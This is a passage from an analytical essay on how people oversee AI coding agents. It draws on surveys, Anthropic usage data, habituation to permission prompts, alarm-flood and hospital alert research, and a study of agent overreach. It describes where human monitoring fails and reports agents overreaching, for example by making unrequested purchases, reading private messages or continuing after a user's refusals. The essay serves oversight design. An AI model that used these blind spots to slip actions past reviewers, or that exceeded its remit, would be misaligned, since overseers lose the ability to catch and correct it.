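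The researchers think the main reason is that these developers split their work into small tasks. The agent finished each one quickly, so there was little to watch. Stepping in could also waste effort. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

They did most of their oversight after the agent had finished, and even then they used shortcuts. Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said the agent's thinking and searching between the plan and the result didn't matter to them. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, because test results are quicker to read than code. They also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd.

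Any of these shortcuts could have missed the refunds fault, which passed the automatic checks and might not have shown up in the plan or in a function name.

The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". This is probably the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because the developer trusts the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. It also shows that a developer can read all the code without being able to judge it.

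The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow. Developers didn't always use them. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a quick prototype.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when the tasks they delegated were fairly small. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a broader and more recent survey of 115 software practitioners. In that survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its reasoning trace, logs or the path it took. But 42.1% of those asked said they sometimes stop reading the reasoning early or skip it because of time, tiredness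 or too much information, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Only 26.2% watch which files the agent reads, the detail at the centre of the Claude Code dispute.

These answers are compatible because the same person may read the trace one day and ignore it the next. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided not to read anything, tested the result, and shipped it when it worked. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the 67.0% is probably too high and the 42.1% too low.

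### What the product logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used product logs rather than self-reports to examine Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

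The same users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents. They have stopped approving every step and now intervene when something goes wrong, which suggests that they are watching in some way.

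That is plausible, but the rate could also be higher because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while users who approve each action can refuse one. An interruption also doesn't show that the user had read the trace. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often tell from how long it is taking. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

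If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so this rate could be high enough or far too low.

Anthropic also looked at customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People are thus least involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

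Since then, users have handed over more of the checking. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Some of those users may have been reading the transcript closely, but the figure can't show how many.

### Keeping a record that few people read

People often won't read the trace as it scrolls past, even if the designer is relying on them to. But the trace may still be worth storing so that investigators can read it after something goes wrong.

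Practitioners seem to agree. In the survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, more than the share who said they skipped the reasoning. One interviewee wanted everything logged, including "the commands that were run, so there could be an audit trail".

But investigators have their own requirements for a record. Suppose a member complains that a refund never reached her balance. An investigator has to find the session, perhaps from months earlier, in which an agent wrote the billing function, and work out what the agent was asked to do, what it read, what it changed and who accepted the result.

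The record has to last that long. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen the reasoning disappear as soon as the final answer arrived. The entries also have to be linked. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to group the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models, so it can study each of those agents' actions but not how they combined. A company that builds its own agent would need to label every request with the session it belongs to, including requests from any sub-agents that the main agent starts. Another interviewee said they couldn't really see what sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were following.

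The log should also record refusals. A third interviewee turned down several requests while debugging with an agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected their refusals. Listing each refusal in order with the commands that came after it would help settle the question. An investigator needs the actual commands, results and file changes, not just the agent's explanation. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

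In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents that involved flight crews. Jarvis objects that such accident reports contain no evidence of where the pilots were looking. Investigators infer that the monitoring was poor because the crew missed something that looks important in hindsight.

Developers could easily face the same judgement. Once somebody knows about the missing refunds, the fault looks obvious in the diff, and the person who accepted it looks careless. A record of what was on the screen, including which sections were collapsed, would at least show whether the fault was displayed to the developer, though not whether she read it. The record would also capture her working habits, and if managers used it to rate employees, they could expect the kind of gaming that Percival and colleagues found.

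Even a complete record helps only after something else has revealed the problem. The investigation in March began because a member checked her balance and complained. If the missing amounts are small and nobody complains, the evidence can sit in the log for years because nobody has a reason to look.

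## Is looking rarely a failure, or a sensible use of attention?

A developer who seldom opens the action log is neglecting her job only if the job requires her to look more often, and nobody has worked out how often it does. Since the 1950s, engineers have had a way to estimate how often people need to check gauges, but psychologists still argue about whether people who check less often than that are complacent.

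### How often an ideal observer would look

John Senders, an engineering psychologist, started from a theorem in communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct it. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) applied this to a person who watches several instruments but can look at only one at a time. An ideal observer looks at each instrument at least 2W times a second, so an instrument that changes twice as fast gets twice as many looks.

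If a pressure gauge has a bandwidth of 0.2 cycles per second, its fastest full swing up and back takes five seconds. An observer has to look at it 0.4 times a second, or once every 2.5 seconds. A look at an aircraft instrument lasts about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, so this one gauge takes up 16% of her time. She can manage about 2.5 looks a second in all, so she has no time for another gauge once the bandwidths of her gauges add up to 1.25 cycles per second.

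Senders and his team tested the rule on high-school students who watched six meters and pressed a switch whenever a needle swung too far. The bandwidths added up to 1.20, close to a full load. After the students had practiced for about ten hours, a camera filmed their eyes. The table gives the averages for the three students with good recordings. These averages are corrected for consecutive looks at the same meter, which can't be separated on film.

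| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Looks observed per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students looked more often at the faster meters, as the theory predicts, but the differences were smaller than it predicts. They looked at the slowest meter nearly four times as often as necessary and at the fastest not quite often enough. Senders and colleagues suggest that people forget a reading during a gap of 10 or 15 seconds and look again even though the needle has barely moved. The signals may also have been easier to predict than the theory assumes.

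One student's recording bears more directly on people who stop reading logs. The fastest meter was dead throughout, which the researchers found out only afterwards. She looked at that meter 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and spread the spare looks over the other five meters. Looking less at a source that never changes is efficient, but it would have left her poorly placed to notice if the meter had started working again.

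The 2W rule suits someone who needs to know the reading at every moment. As Senders and his team acknowledge, most real observers only want to know whether a reading has left its safe range. Such an observer can wait longer after a reading in the middle of the range than after one near the limit. She should look again once the chance of a breach justifies the trouble. If p is that chance, M the cost of missing a breach and c the cost of a look, the simplest version of the rule is to look when

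pM > c.

Even a perfect observer who follows this rule will miss things, because she accepts a small risk between looks, and because sometimes two instruments need checking at once and she can only look at one.

An action log keeps a record of past events, while a gauge shows only the current reading. An overseer can therefore read a log entry late without harm, unless the damage has become permanent by then. How soon an overseer needs to look depends on how soon the agent's actions become hard to undo, which may have little to do with how fast new entries appear.

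### What draws attention in practice

Real people don't allocate their looks by bandwidth and cost alone. The model that Jarvis cited in his cockpit study is called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his collaborators developed it from earlier work on optimal sampling, including Senders's. It scores how strongly an area of the screen or cockpit attracts attention:

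P(A) = sS − efEF + (exEX)(vV)

S is salience, or how much the area stands out, for example by flashing or moving. EF is the effort of getting to it, such as turning the head or opening a tab. EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there, which corresponds roughly to Senders's bandwidth. V is the value of that information to the task. The lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects the people concerned. P can be negative or greater than one, so it works better as a score for comparing areas than as a probability.

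The product of expectancy and value ought to guide attention, because neither justifies a look by itself. The second hand of a clock is always moving, but a pilot on a long cruise hardly needs it. A fire warning light is very important but almost never changes, so staring at it would waste time. Designers rely on salience instead, by making the light flash when there is a fire.

Salience helps only when what stands out is also important, because movement attracts the eye whether or not it is useful. It is partly reasonable to weigh effort, since a look that takes ten seconds leaves less time for other things than one that takes half a second. But effort may also keep people from information that would have been worth the ten seconds.

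The following invented scores, with every weight set to 1, show how the two can distort an overseer's attention.

| | S | EF | EX | V | EX × V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace scrolling in view | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Action log behind a tab | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.13 |

Based on expectancy and value alone, the log should get 50% more attention than the reasoning trace. When salience and effort are included, the reasoning trace gets much more attention than the log. An overseer in this position looks at the wrong thing because of the designer's choices, and telling her to be more careful wouldn't change those choices.

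The model predicts fairly well where pilots look. Wickens and Sebok compared it with pilots' scanning in a realistic, automated Boeing 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual attention. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built it into NASA software to guide the attention of simulated human operators. But the model also describes people whom salience and effort have misled, so a good fit doesn't mean that the pilots were looking in the best places.

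It also points to a weakness that even sensible observers share. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended version against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events. They note that many aircraft accidents happened partly because nobody noticed an unexpected, inconspicuous event away from the centre of vision. For such an event, S and EX are close to zero. Noticing it may be hugely valuable, but that value counts for little when multiplied by an expectancy near zero.

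### The complacency experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence that people watch automation too little. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored the aircraft's systems.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, gives the details. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the needle on one of four gauges shifted from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

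For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers suspected that people who saw constant reliability would form an opinion of the software early and stop questioning it.

The group with variable reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. In the 1993 article, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse after about 20 minutes with the automation.

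Among people whose software had constant reliability, the level of reliability made no significant difference to how well they detected the faults it missed. Those whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose software missed two, although they had far more evidence that it needed watching. The earlier report calls this somewhat surprising. It suggests that a steady pattern can make people monitor automation less closely even when it is plainly poor.

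Both groups had detected most faults during practice, when they handled all three tasks by hand, so inability doesn't explain the misses. People were also very good at monitoring when it was their only task, however reliable the software was. When the researchers turned the automation off in the last 20 minutes to imitate a complete failure, the constant group improved but still didn't reach the other group's level.

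The constant group missed more faults than the variable group but was no better at steering or managing fuel. Neglecting the gauges could be reasonable if it helped people steer better, but without a visible benefit it is hard to explain as a sensible trade.

In other circumstances, shifting attention away from an automated task does help. In a separate experiment, also in the 1992 report, automating one of the three tasks improved people's performance on others. When software took over the steering, for example, participants detected more gauge faults at first, though the gain faded with practice. Automation is useful largely because it lets people attend less to the automated task, so an overseer who watched it as closely as before would lose most of that benefit.

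Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found that complacency appears mainly when other work competes for the person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found a similar pattern in automation bias, in which people miss problems that a decision aid fails to mention or follow its advice when it is wrong. This bias also affects experts and can affect teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. They see complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both.

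If that is right, a company can't assume that developers will become better overseers by using agents for longer. Telling them in a manual to stay alert wouldn't do much good either.

### Compared with what?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency means looking less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer will miss some faults, because she has other things to watch, so a missed fault alone does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to calculate the optimal rate and measure how often people actually look.

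The 1993 result was a detection rate, so it can't show whether people looked too rarely, looked at the wrong moment, or looked at a needle without taking it in. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The passage is quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to provide the missing standard. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind, assigning a penalty to each strategy, and applied the model to previously published data. In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

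People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency doesn't explain the poor performance.

That weakens the charge of complacency, but it doesn't show that the participants monitored well. Their choices still led to larger penalties than necessary. The verdict also depends on the penalties in the model, which the original instructions left vague. As Parasuraman and colleagues describe them, the instructions were to focus on steering and fuel while also supervising the automation. They didn't specify how many seconds of good steering a missed fault was worth.

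Most developers have even less information. They seldom know how often an agent makes a serious mistake in their kind of work, so they estimate it from what they have seen. A short run of successes is weak evidence. If an agent causes harm once in every 1,000 actions, a developer who watches 200 actions has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm. If the agent were ten times safer, that chance would be about 98%.

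A British railway incident shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Aerossurance, drawing on an official investigation, recounts that a track team near Doncaster in May 2015 walked back from its work site while trains were still running, and nothing happened. After lunch the team assumed it could safely do the same again, and had a near miss. All its members later agreed that complacency had played a part. It would be equally accurate to say that they acted sensibly on an estimate of the risk that was far too low, partly because the first walk had been uneventful.

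The remedy depends on why a person rarely looks. Someone who knows the risk and doesn't bother to look may need supervision, while someone who misjudges the risk needs better information, such as a record of how often the agent's past work was faulty.

A third possibility is that people want to keep looking but can't. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. An optimal observer who never tires is a useful benchmark for a design, but it would be unfair to discipline an employee for falling short of that standard.

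### Two hundred actions an hour

We can apply the same reasoning to an agent, using invented but plausible numbers. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and each has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, which comes to one harm every five hours. Suppose also that a check takes 15 seconds and catches 80% of the harms it covers.

Now suppose that ten of the 200 actions, such as payments, deletions and emails to customers, are irreversible and account for 80% of the risk.

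| | Time per hour of agent work | Harms caught per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 200 actions | 50 minutes | 0.16 |
| Check the 10 irreversible actions | 2.5 minutes | 0.128 |
| Check the other 190 actions | 47.5 minutes | 0.032 |

Checking only the irreversible actions provides 80% of the benefit in 5% of the time. An overseer would spend nearly 25 hours on the remaining checks for each harm they prevented.

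Whether those 25 hours are worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. By the rule pM > c, adjusted for checks that work only 80% of the time, one of the 190 ordinary actions is worth checking if the harm would take the overseer more than about 25 hours to put right. For one of the ten irreversible actions, the threshold is about 20 minutes. On these numbers, a developer who ignores most of the trace but reads every payment and deletion is using her time well, and she may be more useful than one who looks more diligent because he skims all 200 lines at a steady pace.

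The calculation depends heavily on the designer having picked the right ten actions. If they carry only 30% of the risk, checking them catches 0.048 harms an hour and misses 0.152. The edit that dropped the refunds could easily be among the other 190, since a developer can restore an old version of a file in seconds. The harm would come after the agent's session had ended, when the faulty function sent members the wrong bills.

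Some harms are visible only across many actions. An overseer could check every step taken by the biased hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined and find nothing wrong. To find this kind of harm, somebody has to compare outcomes over weeks, which is a different job from reading a trace.

The assumed 15 seconds is also too short for someone who hasn't followed the work. The 80% catch rate may fall too, because people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

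The calculation also doesn't count what an overseer learns from checking. If she never looks at the 190 ordinary actions, she won't discover whether the estimate of their risk is wrong. Checking ten of them at random each hour would take another 2.5 minutes. If the estimate is right, these checks would hardly ever prevent harm. But if one in 100 of those actions were harmful, she would find one after about 12 hours of agent work on average, and could then change the list.

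The overseer has to make the ten selected checks before the actions take effect, so the agent has to wait for her, and she needs an alert when it is waiting.

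## Do interruptions make people check?

An interruptive alert is a message that someone has to answer before going on with their work. It appears whether or not anyone goes looking for it, unlike the antibiotic dashboard in Massachusetts, which depended on people's curiosity. An agent's permission prompt works the same way. But a person can answer either one with a single click, without reading it. People who ran process plants learned decades ago that operators can't think about every message when they get too many.

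### Alarm floods

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have drained liquid from a vessel stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and the plant kept pumping liquid in. About five hours later, flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its guidance *Why is alarm management an issue?* that staff faced "a barrage of alarms" for those five hours. HSE's investigation found that in the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

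Two guides came out afterwards that ABB, a supplier of control systems, credits with changing how engineers design alarms. EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Safety Centre of IChemE, a chemical engineers' institution, sets out both guides' limits.

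In steady operation, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes roughly that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant respond. An average above two every ten minutes is poor. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the flood threshold.

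Under the same limits, about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more than 5% are high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

These targets are hard to meet. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of Esso operators who had to deal with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, when the steady-state target is at most 144. Esso investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

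The IChemE Safety Centre warns that an overloaded operator may notice that something is wrong but give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way. The operator then misses the useful alarms along with the useless ones.

An agent that takes 200 actions an hour and asks about each one would produce 33 prompts every ten minutes. Asking only about the ten irreversible actions in the earlier example would still produce 1.7 every ten minutes, which is above the target. A prompt usually takes less work than a plant alarm, so the alarm target doesn't apply exactly. But a sensible limit for prompts would also be based on the time a person needs to judge each one properly.

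Plant engineers also define an alarm more strictly than agent designers define a prompt. An alarm has to indicate a problem that requires action, and HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response. Most permission prompts wouldn't meet the engineers' definition, because a request to run a routine command doesn't indicate a problem.

### Why most alerts are false

An agent designer could meet that definition by adding a detector that interrupts the overseer only when an action looks harmful. Suppose 0.1% of actions are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag nine of the ten harmful ones and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About one alert in 12 would be for a harmful action.

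The earlier formula for the share of justified stops gives the same answer:

0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.083.

The detector is good by most standards. Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. The table shows what would help.

| | Harmful actions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
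|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Perfect detection | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Only the ten irreversible actions | 1.6% | 90% | 1% | 59% |

Even if the detector catches every harmful action, the overseer's experience barely changes, because false alarms still far outnumber real ones. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, as does running the detector only where harm is more likely. In the earlier example, the ten irreversible actions carried 80% of the risk, so each had a 1.6% chance of causing harm, and most alerts about them would be real. However, the detector would then never examine the actions that carry the other 20%.

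### How people treat alarms they doubt

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

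Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they turn out to be real, is usually a bad compromise if the alarms all look alike. If a quarter of alarms are real and someone answers a random quarter of them, she will miss about three-quarters of the real ones, and most of her answers will still be wasted. Since each alarm is equally likely to be real, she should answer all of them if the harm from missing a real one justifies the effort of checking, and ignore all of them otherwise. Answering some makes sense only if she can tell which alarms are more likely to be real.

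If only one alert in 12 is real, an overseer who matched their response rate to the share of real alerts would respond to about 8% of alerts. The detector flags 90% of harmful actions, so only about 7% of harmful actions would get a response. This is an extrapolation, because the students never faced alarms that unreliable.

People should therefore respond to warnings more often when the warnings are more accurate. But even warnings that are always accurate lose their effect when people see them repeatedly, which is called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically at only the second exposure.

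Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), studied the effect in ordinary life. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to delete their photos, charge their credit card, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on this list and knew they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many such apps.

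At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%. Those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example with a new layout or an animation, still rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation can happen even when warnings are infrequent. Other causes, such as boredom or finding that nothing bad happened after a risky installation, could explain some of the decline, but not the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, because both had those reasons to relax. A day or more without warnings also made students slightly more likely to heed the next one.

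Vance and colleagues review an earlier online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialogue repeatedly and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Permission prompts pose a similar challenge because their frame and buttons stay the same while the command inside changes. Varying the frame might draw people's eyes back to the prompt, but it wouldn't help them understand the command.

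### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have interrupted professionals on a large scale for years. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software often shows an alert before the order can go through. The doctor can override the alert, dismissing it without doing what it advises. Across 34 studies in Asia, Europe and the United States, doctors and other prescribers overrode between 55% and 98% of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) also reports that prescribers override most of them, although the alerts have proved useful.

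A high override rate may come from good judgment rather than negligence. If one alert in 12 is real, a perfect doctor overrides 92% of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision, so it doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue or unsafe care. Ray and Wilson (2026) reviewed the existing reviews and found that the criteria for alert fatigue are poorly defined.

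The clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* blamed the volume of alerts and the number of false ones. They are probably right, but it would take a trial to show whether patients are better off with the alerts than without them, because neither the clinicians' complaints nor the override rates measure that.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of 6,030 patients at six hospitals. All of them had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can overlook. For half of the patients, an alert with a set of suggested orders popped up when a clinician opened their record. The alerts made no detectable difference to how patients fared. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis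 or died, compared with 20.9% of the others.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, though, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6% with usual care. These hospitals treated only 765 of the patients, so it could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't explain the difference by the care the patients received. The result doesn't show that such alerts kill people, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra alert is harmless.

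The alert led clinicians to follow some recommended practices more often, so attention wasn't the only obstacle. Because acute kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, the alert had no defined response, in HSE's terms, and clinicians who took it seriously still had to work out what to do.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click by reflex. That may be right, but an approval rate, like an override rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the actions were harmful. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a flawless reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

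Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

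The classifier also caught nearly everything that the testers did. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only six of those (about 5%), so they would have been a poor second check in this experiment.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, though part of it may be because people who get through 50 prompts in a session are faster clickers to begin with. Tiredness within the session can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because more than four in five missed it even early on. Perhaps they had already learned to click through prompts elsewhere, or couldn't read the command well enough to see the danger.

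The testers also had little reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, the environment was built for the study, and no harm could result. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help show whether the few who refused recognized the danger or were just cautious.

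Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It built the classifier and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which also makes the product more convenient. In an earlier article, Anthropic warned that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how typical testers behave, not how well a careful person can do.

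Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and used a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

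Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these rules are narrow and sensible, but others allow any Python script, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A designer who adds prompts should expect some users to respond by removing the protection altogether.

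### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge badly when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the task. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

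Some participants had to approve every action. For others, a model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants chose whether to allow, forbid, or be asked each time about four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and looking at private information. All other actions ran automatically for this group.

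| | Approve every action | Model asks about some | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved, when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under their rules, they approved 133 by hand and 15 ran automatically.

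Some of this caution was reasonable, because a ban on all spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a ban there would have blocked nothing they needed. They couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and only ten of the 35 chose such a ban.

People also didn't always stick to what they had said they wanted. Before the task, Yan asked everyone how the assistant should treat examples of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later saw a prompt about the matching action under an "ask" rule. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the study can't show why.

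The study also can't show why the rule-writers approved more overreach than the others when prompted. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They saw prompts only for the actions their own rules sent back, so the groups' approval rates aren't based on identical situations. People in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so asking users how safe they feel would not have revealed the difference.

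An action can also count as overreach without doing harm. Among the people who had to approve each action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The money and messages were imaginary. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved each action remained significant, but the difference between the rules group and the group with model review did not.

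The model-review group provides a rough test of whether people take prompts more seriously when fewer are false alarms. Overreach accounted for 39% of prompts when people had to approve all 18 actions, and 70% when the model filtered out the routine ones. With the filter, people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they didn't block more overreach. The session may have been too short for the filter to matter. Nobody told participants which approvals had been mistakes either, so they had little chance to learn that most prompts concerned overreach.

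Even the weakest group in this study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The study's prompts described each action in plain words, with the recipient or amount, while a coding agent may show a shell command. Overreach was also common in the study, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered more.

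### Prompts that people still read

People respond more to interruptions than to messages they can ignore. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that healthcare providers responded much more to interruptive alerts about patients who smoke than to non-interruptive ones. The researchers therefore opposed switching off the interruptive alerts. But providers who postponed an alert saved no time over those who completed it, partly because the alert came back. The researchers suggested waiting longer before showing a postponed alert again, or showing it at most two or three times per visit.

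Doctors also heed some drug alerts far more than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate held steady at between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024.

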